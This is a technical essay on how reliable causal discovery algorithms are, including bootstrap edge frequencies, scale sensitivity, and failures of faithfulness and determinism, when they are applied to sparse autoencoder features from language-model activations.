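The choice between the bootstrap and subsampling looks like a technicality, but it changes the frequencies a lot. Banerjee and colleagues worked out why. If row i appears wᵢ times in a bootstrap sample, the effective sample size is

n² / Σwᵢ² ≈ n/2,

because the average of wᵢ² is about 2. A bootstrap sample of 400 rows has about as much information as 200 distinct rows, but PC and GES count 400 and are too confident as a result.

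If an edge doesn't exist, its estimated partial correlation in the original sample varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n. The estimate in a bootstrap sample varies around the original estimate with about the same standard error. The two errors add up, so the test statistic has a variance of 2, while the test assumes 1. The absent edge therefore passes the test's cutoff of 1.96 in about 17% of bootstrap samples on average, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96/√2 = 1.39 in absolute value. A half-subsample is a smaller sample with no repeated rows, and the test uses its true size, so the absent edge appears in 5% of half-subsamples on average.

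These are averages over many possible original datasets. Within one dataset, a false edge that was already close to significant will come back again and again. The table gives approximate figures for a single test at the 5% level with 400 inputs:

| | Bootstrap | Half-subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Absent edge: average frequency | 17% | 5% |
| Absent edge: chance of a frequency above 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
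| Absent edge: chance of a frequency above 90% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| True partial correlation 0.18: average frequency | 88% | 72% |
| True partial correlation 0.18: chance of a frequency above 90% | 65% | 33% |

An absent edge has a 5% chance of appearing in most bootstrap samples, the same as the original test's error rate, because the bootstrap frequency passes 50% at about the point where the original estimate passes the significance threshold. For a single test, a majority vote over bootstrap samples therefore gives the same result as the original test. If none of the 2,016 pairs of 64 features had an edge, about 100 false edges would appear in most bootstrap samples, compared with 11 in most half-subsamples. But half-subsampling also makes a real edge of moderate strength much less likely to reach a frequency of 90%.

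GES has the same problem because of its score. With 400 rows and the standard penalty, it adds an absent edge in about 1.5% of fresh samples but in about 8% of bootstrap samples. Banerjee and colleagues show that using n/2 in the BIC formula is nearly the same as keeping n and doubling the penalty. An uncorrected bootstrap therefore acts like a corrected one with half the penalty. So bootstrapping GES at the default setting in effect tests the stability of a more permissive algorithm than the one that produced the published graph.

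### Does an 80% frequency mean an 80% chance of being right?

If frequencies were calibrated, about 80% of the edges that appear in 80% of resamples would exist in the true graph. Checking this requires data from known graphs. Banerjee and colleagues generated random graphs with 20 variables (250 graphs per setting) or 100 variables (50 graphs), in which each variable had an average of two or six neighbours. They simulated linear Gaussian data with 40 to 10,240 rows and drew 100 resamples from each dataset in each of four ways: the plain bootstrap, the bootstrap with the corrected sample size, 50% subsampling and 90% subsampling. On every resample they ran fGES, a fast version of GES, and BOSS (best order score search), which searches over orderings of the variables. They ran both algorithms with the standard BIC penalty and with a doubled one.

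They scored the frequencies as if they were forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the frequency and the truth, where the truth is 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge. The expected calibration error groups pairs with similar frequencies, compares each group's average frequency with the share of its pairs that really have an edge, and averages the gaps. Zero is perfect on both. For the sparse graphs with 100 variables, the results were roughly as follows:

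| | Brier score, smallest samples | Brier score, 10,240 rows | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, corrected size | 0.04–0.05 | below 0.02 | below 0.05 |
| Bootstrap, plain | 0.10–0.12 | below 0.02 | as high as 0.07–0.08, even with 10,240 rows |
| 90% subsampling | between the two | below 0.02 | below 0.02 |

No method was best in every setting, but the corrected bootstrap with the standard penalty and 90% subsampling with the doubled penalty both did well in many. Subsampling at 50% behaved much like the corrected bootstrap. The plain bootstrap did particularly badly with BOSS.

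These scores are less impressive than they look. A graph with 100 variables and an average of two neighbours per variable has about 100 edges among 4,950 pairs. If the scores average over all pairs, giving every pair a frequency of zero would produce a Brier score of 0.02, which is better than every method's score at the smallest sample sizes. The calibration error has a similar weakness. Suppose 50 pairs have a frequency of 0.9 but only half of them are real edges. This would seriously mislead anyone reading the graph, yet it would add only 0.004 to the average error, because most of the thousands of pairs being averaged have frequencies near zero.

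Precision, the share of reported edges that are real, is closer to what a reader of the graph needs. In sparse graphs with 20 variables, Banerjee and colleagues got a precision above 0.8 with 100 rows by keeping only the edges that BOSS returned in at least half of the resamples. A single run of BOSS needed about 1,000 rows to do as well. In the denser graphs, resampling gave a precision above 0.9 with 100 rows. So resampling removes edges that appear only because of the particular sample, and it helps most when data are scarce.

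*Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (Kummerfeld and Rix, 2019), an earlier paper co-written by that work's senior author, gives a more mixed picture. It compared the bootstrap with 90% subsampling, using GES and 200 resamples. On linear Gaussian data from graphs with 100 variables and 100 edges, bootstrap frequencies were typically within 10 percentage points of the true rate and tended to be too low, while subsampling frequencies were typically within 5 points and tended to be too high.

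Kummerfeld and Rix always doubled the BIC penalty, which happens to be about the right correction for repeated rows. Their good result for the plain bootstrap therefore need not conflict with the later study.

Kummerfeld and Rix also simulated data from two networks of categorical variables built by medical experts, one of liver disorders (70 variables) and one of birth asphyxia (20 variables). Subsampling was poorly calibrated on both. The bootstrap was well calibrated on the liver network but poorly calibrated on the other, and frequencies were more often too high than too low. They wrote that it was unclear why calibration was good in some cases and bad in others. This is a problem for anyone working with real data, because measuring calibration requires the true graph.

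The multiscale bootstrap can correct the bootstrap frequency, at least as a measure of sampling error. Some researchers treat the frequency as a p-value and reject a hypothesis such as "X affects Y positively" if fewer than 5% of bootstrap samples agree with it. Komatsu and colleagues, who applied the multiscale bootstrap to LiNGAM, point out that this gives the wrong error rate and that ordinary bootstrapping tends to produce overconfidence in wrong hypotheses. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) with the ordinary bootstrap, but on the order of n^(−3/2) with the multiscale bootstrap.

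The method draws bootstrap samples of several sizes n*, some smaller than n and some larger, and records how the frequency changes with σ² = n/n*. It converts each frequency to a z-value, multiplies it by σ, and fits a curve. In the simplest case the curve is a straight line, β₀ + β₁σ², where β₀ reflects the data's distance from the boundary of the hypothesis and β₁ reflects the boundary's curvature. An ordinary bootstrap has σ² = 1 and gives a p-value of Φ(−(β₀ + β₁)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Extending the line to σ² = −1, which corresponds to a sample size of −n, gives the corrected p-value, Φ(−(β₀ − β₁)). If β₀ is 1.5 and β₁ is 0.3, the ordinary p-value is 0.036 and the corrected one is 0.115, so a 5% test rejects the hypothesis only with the ordinary p-value.

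In simulations with two and six variables, Komatsu and colleagues found that the corrected p-values were much closer to the uniform distribution that valid p-values should have. The correction required 13,000 runs of LiNGAM per dataset, with 1,000 resamples at each of 13 sample sizes. It makes the frequency a more accurate estimate of what LiNGAM would return on other samples, but it doesn't test whether LiNGAM's assumptions hold.

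### Edges that are stable and wrong

More data doesn't remove an edge that comes from a missing variable, as in the earlier example of two neurons with a shared input. If the missing variable gives two features a partial correlation of 0.10, PC, testing at the 5% level, joins them in an average of 51% of bootstrap samples with 400 inputs, 88% with 1,300 and 99.9% with 4,000.

In *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026) simulated pairs of variables in which X affects Y, with 100 datasets of 3,000 rows in each setting, and bootstrapped DirectLiNGAM. They also tested, separately for each direction, whether a straight line with independent noise fits the data.

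| Simulated relationship | Bootstraps with the correct direction | Bootstraps with the wrong direction | Most common result of the separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 99.6% | 0.4% | only the correct direction fits (96.9%) |
| Mild curve (power of 1.5) | 0% | 100% | neither direction fits (100%) |
| Strong curve (power of 3) | 0% | 100% | neither direction fits (100%) |
| Straight line, all Gaussian | 42.9% | 57.1% | both directions fit (97.6%) |

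With the mild curve, a straight-line fit leaves some of the curve in the residuals, so they depend on the predictor whichever variable is the predictor. DirectLiNGAM picks the direction with the weaker dependence, which here was always the wrong one. Anyone who looked only at the edge frequencies would trust this result slightly more than the correct one in the first row.

In the Gaussian case, the data contain no information about the direction, so the bootstrap frequencies are close to even. Resampling can therefore reveal that an algorithm's choice of direction is arbitrary, but not that it is consistently wrong. The separate tests detect both problems because they can reject both directions or neither. However, Prakash and colleagues developed these tests only for two variables, and applying them pair by pair to a larger set could produce a cycle.

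The errors on real data were less dramatic. In two experiments with a ball rolling down a track, the initial speed obviously affects the later speed, but DirectLiNGAM's output had the edge reversed, with a bootstrap frequency of 61% both times. A careful reader would treat 61% as weak evidence, but the bootstrap frequencies in the simulations gave no such reason for doubt.

Applied researchers often take an edge's stability under resampling directly as evidence that the edge is correct. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) simulated 6,000 trials of a robot pouring marbles into a container and ran PC on 1,000 bootstrap samples to learn what causes spillage. They counted an edge as stable if it appeared in more than half of the samples. Every edge in their graph had a frequency above 0.75, which, they wrote, "increases our confidence in the correctness of the discovered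 causal structure".

But one of their five variables, the poured volume relative to the target's capacity, is by definition the fullness of the source container divided by the relative capacity of the two containers. Once you know the fullness, relative volume and relative capacity carry the same information. The data therefore can't determine which of them has the direct edge to spillage. The graph has the edge from relative volume, and that must come from something else, such as the form of the statistical test, which stays the same in every resample. Maldonado and colleagues also got the same graph from four other algorithms, but all of them used the same test.

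Algorithms that make different assumptions can disagree, as in a brain-imaging study by Kumbasar, Kumbasar and Adali (2026), *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery*. They analysed resting-state scans of 250 healthy people, with 224 time points per person, and tried to work out which of seven brain networks influence which. They drew 500 bootstrap samples of people, not of time points, and counted how often each network came out as an ancestor of another, meaning that a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

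Two of their methods infer direction from different properties of the noise. WASOBI uses only how each noise term correlates with itself over time, while ERBM also uses non-Gaussianity. ERBM made the subcortical network SC3 an ancestor of another, SC2, in 79% of resamples, while WASOBI gave the reverse order in 86%.

Both methods assume a single graph without cycles for the whole group, and in such a graph the two networks can't be ancestors of each other. At least one of these stable results is therefore wrong, and both are wrong if neither network influences the other. We can't use the frequencies to choose between them, because the 86% result is more stable but ERBM was the more stable method overall, with an average gap of 0.73 between the frequencies of opposite directions, compared with 0.57 for WASOBI and 0.45 for DirectLiNGAM.

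Kumbasar and colleagues acknowledge that greater stability doesn't imply agreement between methods or establish a unique graph. They still use stability to compare methods because nobody knows the true graph for these brain networks. But a program could get a perfect stability score of 1 by ignoring the data and drawing an arrow from every column to every later column.

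## Which edges change when the data are generated differently?

A bootstrap sample contains only rows from the original dataset, so it has the same units, noise and mix of inputs. If an edge depends on one of these, it keeps reappearing across resamples. Testing for that dependence requires changing how the data are generated and running the algorithm again. In interpretability, a new prompt template makes this kind of change, whereas retraining the SAE replaces the variables themselves.

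### Doubling the values of one variable reverses the arrow

Suppose X has variance 1 and Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1, so Y has variance 2. NOTEARS and DAGMA minimise the squared error summed over all the variables. In the graph X → Y, X has no parent, so its whole variance of 1 counts as error. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of 1, for a total of 2. In the graph Y → X, Y's whole variance of 2 counts as error, and predicting X from Y leaves 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Least squares therefore selects the true direction, X → Y.

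Now suppose we record X in units half the size, so that all its values double:

| Data | Variance of X | Variance of Y | Error for X → Y | Error for Y → X | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | X → Y |
| X doubled | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Y → X |
| Both standardised | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |

The arrow reverses although nothing causal has changed. In general, the total error is the sum of the two variances minus r² times the variance of the supposed effect, where r is the correlation. Least squares therefore always points the arrow at the variable with the larger variance. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) derive the result for this case.

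Resampling doesn't reveal the problem. With 400 rows of Gaussian data, the two variances differ by almost ten standard errors on a log scale, both before and after the doubling, so practically every bootstrap sample gives X → Y in the original units and Y → X in the new units.

Rescaling can also reverse arrows in graphs with more variables. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, simulated 1,000 rows from a linear model with four variables. NOTEARS came close to the true weights on the raw data, but it reversed an arrow when they standardised every variable to a variance of 1. DirectLiNGAM found the correct graph both times. Kaiser and Sipos also multiplied one variable by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which turned it from a source of arrows into a target. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, report that they could steer the graph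 by manipulating variances, even when they could change only some of them.

A difference in scale can also create a false edge. Suppose two features are unrelated, but the standard deviation of one is ten times that of the other. With 400 rows, a typical chance correlation of 0.05 gives the edge into the more variable feature a weight of 0.5. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, this edge passes the usual NOTEARS cutoff of 0.3 in about 55% of samples, but it almost never would if we standardised the features first.

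Changing units doesn't affect the graphs learned by PC, GES with the BIC score, or DirectLiNGAM, because it doesn't change correlations, BIC comparisons between graphs, or the independence of residuals. In *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026), standardising data from 20-variable graphs made no difference to GES. CoLiDE, the continuous optimisation method that the paper examines, did better than others of its kind but was still somewhat sensitive to scale.

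### Variance gave away the answer in simulations

NOTEARS looked very accurate in simulations, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald traced much of this accuracy to how the data were simulated. Researchers usually draw edge weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2 and give every variable noise of a similar size. The variance of each variable then comes from both its causes and its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

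They measure this with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations.

To show how much this helps, they wrote a deliberately simple baseline, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On raw data from 50-variable graphs, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method based on likelihood. On standardised data, sortnregress was no better than using a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse than on raw data. The version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances also got worse, but the version that allows unequal variances improved.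 That version's first optimisation steps favour arrows into low-variance variables, which is usually the wrong direction in raw simulated data.

They also tried to tell a chain X₁ → X₂ → … from its reverse. The two belong to the same equivalence class, so PC and GES leave the direction open. With the usual range of weights, two simple rules got the direction right this often:

| Rule | 3 variables, raw | 3 variables, standardised | 10 variables, raw | 10 variables, standardised |
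|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances increase along the chain | 97.5% | 50.1% | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| Regression coefficients increase along the chain | 62.6% | 73.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Standardising makes the first rule fail but improves the second. In the chain X₁, X₂ = X₁ + noise, X₃ = X₂ + noise, with every noise variance equal to 1, the variables have variances 1, 2 and 3, so noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variance. The correlation therefore rises from 0.71 between the first two variables to 0.82 between the last two. Standardising doesn't change these correlations.

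*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second measure based on this pattern, *R²-sortability*. A variable's R² is the share of its variance that a regression on all the other variables explains. R²-sortability is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with a lower R² to one with a higher R². In the three-variable chain, the R² values are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.67, so R² rises along two of the three paths and R²-sortability is 0.67.

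In simulations of 1,000 models with 20 variables each, sorting the standardised variables by R² matched or beat fast GES on ordinary random graphs when R²-sortability was close to 1. On graphs with a few highly connected hubs, it beat both PC and fast GES in all but the least sortable cases.

R² sorting was less successful on real data. The test used 853 rows of the immune-cell data that Zheng and colleagues also used, with a 17-edge version of the agreed network. R²-sortability was fairly high, at 0.82, but the graph from R² sorting still needed an average of 14.4 edge additions, deletions or reversals to match the agreed network. PC needed 11.4, fast GES 12.8, a random order 16.2 and a graph with no edges 17. The scoring gave PC and fast GES some advantage by resolving their undirected edges in their favour where possible.

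### Simulators that standardise as they go

In a large simulated graph, variables far down the causal order are almost exact functions of their parents, and standardising the finished dataset does not change this. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* by standardising each variable before generating its effects.

NOTEARS did worse on data standardised during generation than on raw data, but better than on data standardised afterwards. PC and GES also did better on the data standardised during generation, especially with large graphs. So the loss of the variance order explains only part of NOTEARS's drop after ordinary standardising. Another part comes from the very unequal noise levels that ordinary standardising leaves behind.

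Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, ran the same algorithms on data from six generators. NOTEARS was the most accurate on data from the standard generator, but its accuracy dropped the most on all the others. It did especially badly on DAG Onion data, where variance tends to fall along the causal order. PC did best on data from a generator that sets noise to exactly half of each variable's variance.

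Banerjee and colleagues used the DAG Onion generator for all their tests of edge frequencies. The algorithms they tested, fGES and BOSS, use a score that doesn't depend on the variables' units, but the calibration they measured could still differ with another generator. One response is to make the generator an explicit setting, as in the benchmark tool *CausalProfiler* (2025), where users specify the distribution of causal models to sample from.

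Herman and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect variance to grow along the arrows in real systems, because the number of causes in a graph is a modelling choice. If we drop X₁ from the chain above, X₂ still has variance 2 but no longer has any ancestors. They also cite work on two real systems, a river network and a laboratory device, whose sortability patterns were at opposite extremes.

### The scale of an SAE coefficient is a convention

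A neural network is a partial exception to that argument, because it has a real first layer and variance could increase with depth. But an algorithm that used this increase would only recover the order of the layers, which researchers already know from the code. Variance doesn't show the order of features within a layer, and the variance of SAE features is partly arbitrary.

If we halve the direction d₁ in an SAE's sum c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … and double its coefficient c₁, the sum stays the same. The scale of c₁ therefore depends on a convention, such as giving every direction a length of 1.

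Normalising each layer separately can reverse arrows between layers, because it multiplies their features by different constants and so can change which variance is larger. Multiplying all the activations by one constant doesn't change which variance is larger, but it does change the relative weight of a fixed sparsity penalty.

The inputs also affect each feature's variance. A feature that takes the value m on a share p of inputs and is zero otherwise has variance p(1 − p)m². With the same m, a feature active on 10% of inputs has about nine times the variance of one active on 1%, and least squares points the arrow from the rarer feature to the more common one. If one feature is rarer in exam questions and the other is rarer in news articles, switching between the two sources reverses the arrow. This is a concern for any feature graph fitted in the style of NOTEARS, such as those of Meherab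 and colleagues.

### Noise, edge strength, density and curves

A change in noise variance can have the same effect as a change of units. Let Y = 0.5X + noise, with the variance of X equal to 1. If the noise has variance 1, Y has variance 1.25, and least squares finds the true direction. If the noise has variance 0.5, Y has variance 0.75, and least squares reverses the arrow. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) notes that the NOTEARS formulation is for linear models with equal noise variances.

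The shape of the noise matters most for LiNGAM, which requires non-Gaussian noise. In 2021 simulations by Reisach and colleagues, DirectLiNGAM did well with exponential and Gumbel noise but not with Gaussian noise. Standardising the data affected NOTEARS similarly under all three types of noise.

An edge can also come and go because the inputs spread its cause over a wider or narrower range. Suppose that raising feature A by one unit always raises feature B by 0.1, and that the noise in B has variance 1. With 400 inputs and a 5% test, conditioning on one other variable that is unrelated to both, PC keeps the edge this often:

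| Variance of A on the chosen inputs | Correlation between A and B | Edge kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 98% |

The causal link has the same strength in all three rows. A study with varied prompts could report this edge as highly stable, while one with a narrow set of prompts could miss it.

In a denser graph, more paths connect each pair of variables, so effects can nearly cancel in more ways. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens in nonlinear simulations. They checked whether every dependence implied by the graph produced a partial rank correlation above a set threshold. For graphs with six variables and an average of one neighbour each, about half the models met this condition at a threshold of 0.03, but only about 20% did at 0.1. With 400 rows, a correlation must be at least about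 0.1 to be significant in PC's 5% test. A smaller share of models met the condition for larger and denser graphs.

More data helped only modestly. Olko and colleagues generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, then scored every possible graph using neural networks of the same form as those that produced the data. They recovered the right structure for 26 of the 90 datasets when each had 250 rows, 34 with 2,500 rows and 35 with 8,000.

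A comparison of four published neural methods used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true edges found and equals 1 for a perfect graph. DiBS had the best score on five-variable graphs (0.85) and the worst on graphs with 30 variables and more neighbours per variable (0.23). DCDI's score rose from 0.60 on the smaller graphs to 0.73 on the larger ones. So testing on only one kind of graph can lead researchers to choose the wrong method for another.

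Changing the inputs can also change the shape of a relationship. If a neuron computes Y = max(0, X), the relationship is a straight line on inputs where X is always positive. Where X is always negative, Y is constant, and no algorithm can find the edge from observations. When the inputs include both positive and negative values of X, the line bends at zero. Simulations by Prakash and colleagues show that even a mild curve can reverse DirectLiNGAM's arrow.

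In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), changing the variables' scales made linear differentiable methods such as NOTEARS and DAGMA perform worse than PC and GES. Nonlinear differentiable methods also got worse, but they almost always still outperformed PC and GES.

### Checks that don't need the true graph

Calculating varsortability requires the true graph, but some checks need only the data and the algorithm. The simplest is to multiply the columns by different constants and rerun the algorithm. The true graph doesn't depend on units, so any edge that appears, disappears or reverses depends on scale. Another check is to count how many arrows in the learned graph point towards the variable with the larger variance. If nearly all do, the algorithm may have done little more than sort the variables by variance.

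Faller and colleagues proposed a different check, self-compatibility, which compares graphs learned on different subsets of the variables. Compatible graphs don't have to be identical. If the true graph is X → Y → Z and we leave out Y, the correct graph for the other two is X → Z. But if the algorithm returns X → Y → Z for all three variables and Z → X for the pair, we can tell that at least one of its graphs is wrong without knowing the true graph.

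This check can expose some edges that survive every resample. In the earlier network with U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, adding Y to the table removes the edge between U and W and leaves no directed path between them, so the graphs with and without Y contradict each other if we read both causally. Someone with 256 SAE features could look for such cases by varying which 64 go into the graph.

However, an algorithm can be consistently wrong. When we apply least squares to pairs of variables, it always points the arrow at the variable with the larger variance, whichever other columns are in the table. These arrows all fit a single ordering, so they never contradict one another, even if they are all backwards. Only the rescaling check would catch this error. Self-compatibility also can't detect a common cause that is missing from every subset, such as a feature the SAE never learned.

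## Which assumptions fail when the data are activations?

Activations break several assumptions that causal discovery algorithms make, and using more inputs or resamples doesn't fix this. A network computes each activation exactly from earlier ones, which conflicts with causal faithfulness. The prompt influences every activation and a feature graph leaves out most features, which conflicts with causal sufficiency. SAE coefficients also have an unusual form, because most are zero and some SAEs fix the number of nonzero coefficients.

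### A copied feature can isolate its own effect

Suppose an early layer writes a feature X into the residual stream and nothing overwrites it. An SAE trained on activations from a few layers later then has a feature Y that equals X on every input. A still later feature Z equals Y plus noise, which stands for everything else that affects Z. The true graph is X → Y → Z. If X and the noise both have variance 1, Y and Z have a correlation of 0.71.

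PC tests X and Z given Y, finds independence, and correctly deletes that edge. Then it tests Y and Z given X. Y is constant given X, so PC deletes this edge too. Z ends up with no edges at all. Every bootstrap sample consists of rows in which Y equals X, so every resample gives the same wrong answer. (In software the partial correlation is 0/0, so rounding can also affect the result.)

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports this in real data. The data were 3,000 US census records with columns for age, sex, occupation and two versions of annual income, one a constant multiple of the other. PC connected the two incomes only to each other, whereas GES connected them to age, sex and occupation.

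GES does better because it adds edges instead of deleting them. In the copy example, it joins Z to X or to Y, since either edge improves the score by the same amount. But something arbitrary, such as column order, has to break the tie, and this can result in the same edge in every resample.

The underlying problem is that the intersection property fails. Under this property, if Z is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y together. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that the property doesn't hold for every distribution, but that when it does hold, each variable has a unique Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the others once their values are known. Here Z has two Markov boundaries, {X} and {Y}, and no amount of data favours either.

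Copies in a network may be slightly inexact, because later layers can write to overlapping directions. The table gives approximate results for 400 fresh inputs when Y = X + a small error and PC tests at the 5% level:

| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation of X and Y | PC joins Z to Y only | PC isolates Z | GES joins Z to X instead of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | tie |
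| 0.02 | 0.9998 | 3% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 95% | under 1% | 0.1% |

PC finds the edge in some samples but not in others. GES connects Z to X in some samples and to Y in others, so each edge can have a moderate frequency even though GES connects Z to one of the two in nearly every sample. Someone who kept only edges with a frequency above 80% would conclude that Z depends on neither.

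The same thing can happen without copies. *Factored space models* (2024) gives the example of a variable Y that is the average of X₁, …, Xₙ, and a variable Z that equals Y plus noise. Z is independent of the X's given Y, and it is also independent of Y given all the X's, because the X's determine Y. The paper concludes that no causal graph has d-separations that match these independencies. If the table includes all the X's and they are independent of one another, PC isolates Z here too, once it conditions on enough of them.

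When one feature is an exact function of others, the first round of tests can also miss an edge. Suppose features A and B are each active on half of the inputs, independently, and C is active when exactly one of them is. Then C is independent of A and of B separately, although the two together determine it. PC deletes all three edges in its first round, and GES never adds one, because no single edge improves the score. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, list this kind of link, along with cancelling paths and determinism, as ways adjacent variables can look independent.

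### Do effects inside a network cancel?

Causal faithfulness is harder to justify for trained networks. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the weights were drawn at random, but a trained network's weights are not, and some components do oppose others.

Researchers noticed this when they ablated parts of language models and the output changed less than they expected. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) was ablated, another compensated. It also found that late MLP layers, which process each token separately, lower the probability of the token that is currently most likely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such self-repair in many later layers of several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

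Self-repair matters for a graph learned from recorded activations only if the compensation is present before any ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation for the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the answer at each step.

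The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas a unit that switches on only after damage would contribute a constant amount up to some point and then jump. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and 52 of those 68 worked against the core neurons. The opposition is therefore present in normal operation, and ablation only releases it. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere.

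The core neurons thus affect the answer along paths with opposite signs, like X in the earlier example, where effects of 1 and −0.83 left a correlation of 0.10. How much the paths cancel varies a lot. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one opposing neuron reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 5.7, compared with a total of 18.8. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the featured neuron reduced it by 0.10 out of 7.8. This is evidence of partial cancellation, which weakens correlations but doesn't remove them as exact cancellation would.

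### Nearly independent is bad enough

With a finite sample, a partial correlation of 0.01 can be hard to distinguish from zero. Statisticians therefore use a stricter assumption, strong faithfulness. A distribution is strongly faithful at a threshold λ if, whenever the true graph does not d-separate two variables given a set of other variables, their partial correlation given that set is larger than λ in absolute value.

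*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) shows that faithfulness can fail even when all effects have the same sign. Suppose X₁ raises X₂ by 0.49 per unit, X₁ and X₂ each raise X₃ by 0.7, and every noise term has variance 1. Conditioning on the common effect X₃ creates a negative dependence between X₁ and X₂, which exactly cancels the positive one because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. PC then deletes the edge between X₁ and X₂.

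They also simulated random linear models with edge weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The table gives results for graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each. The last column shows how many rows PC needs to detect a partial correlation of that size half the time:

| Threshold λ | Share of models that are not strongly faithful | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 400 |
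| 0.01 | about 90% | about 38,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 3.8 million |

Even with 3.8 million rows, most of these small graphs have at least one dependence that PC would miss half the time or more. PC doesn't test every pair given every possible conditioning set, but the share of such graphs falls only slightly if we count just the tests of adjacent pairs with small conditioning sets. Removing weak edges from the simulation helped in sparse graphs but not in dense ones, where many paths can cancel.

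For a tree in which every variable except the root has one parent, Uhler and colleagues prove that the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1), where p is the number of variables. With 64 variables, the bound is 99.9% at a threshold of 0.1 and 47% at 0.01. These figures depend on the uniform weights, so they don't estimate the failure rate for real feature graphs. However, the opposing neurons in language models suggest that training can produce near-cancellations that random weights would produce only by chance.

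Weak dependencies also help explain the nonlinear results of Olko and colleagues, whose exhaustive search recovered 35 of 90 five-variable graphs from 8,000 rows, only one more than from 2,500. An exhaustive search can't stop at a local optimum as GES can, and the fitted networks had the right form, so estimation error is the main remaining explanation. Even with 8,000 rows, almost a quarter of the edges in the average result were wrong. The estimated threshold was around 0.2 for datasets that needed only 20 rows and below 0.05 for those that needed all 8,000.

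### The noise consists of other features

PC, GES and LiNGAM treat each variable as a function of its parents plus its own noise. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) calls this the distinct source assumption, meaning that each variable has a source of randomness that affects other variables only through that variable. Activations inside a network have no such sources, because all their variation comes from the input.

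The noise in a feature graph is whatever the graph leaves out, and the omitted parts all come from the same prompt. Adding the prompt as a column wouldn't help. The prompt determines every activation, so all features are constant given the prompt, and an algorithm that looks for conditional independence would find it between every pair of features.

Most of the omitted parts are features. Meherab and colleagues put 64 of their 256 features into the graph and left out 192. Many weak hidden common causes can together create an edge. Suppose two features in the graph, A and B, have no link between them. Suppose also that the 192 omitted features are independent of each other, and that each has a correlation of 0.03 with both A and B. Together, the omitted features would give A and B a correlation of about 0.17. With 300 questions, PC's first test would keep the edge between A and B about 85%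 of the time. Adding any one omitted feature to the table would hardly change the edge, and a correlation of 0.03 is too small to detect with 300 questions.

Meherab and colleagues trained their SAE to minimize the squared difference between the activation vector and its reconstruction, but a reconstruction from 13 features will still have some error. Later layers of the network receive the original vector, including the part the SAE missed. If that part affects two later features, it is a common cause with no column in the table.

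The training objective contains two further penalties, one on large coefficients and one on every covariance between different features. The second pushes the SAE toward uncorrelated features before anyone runs a causal discovery algorithm to find out how the features depend on each other. A different penalty could therefore give a different graph for the same network.

### What could an arrow within one layer mean?

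Features read from the same vector, such as the layer 12 features of Meherab and colleagues, can't cause one another in the forward pass. Neither can features at different positions in the same layer, because a transformer's layer 12 takes as input what layer 11 produced at earlier tokens, not what layer 12 produced there.

An experiment can seem to contradict this. If someone subtracts feature 18 from the vector and runs the SAE again on the result, feature 40 may change. This can happen because the two features have overlapping directions, or because the SAE keeps only the 13 strongest features, so removing one makes room for another. Both are properties of the SAE, and neither requires the rest of the network to run.

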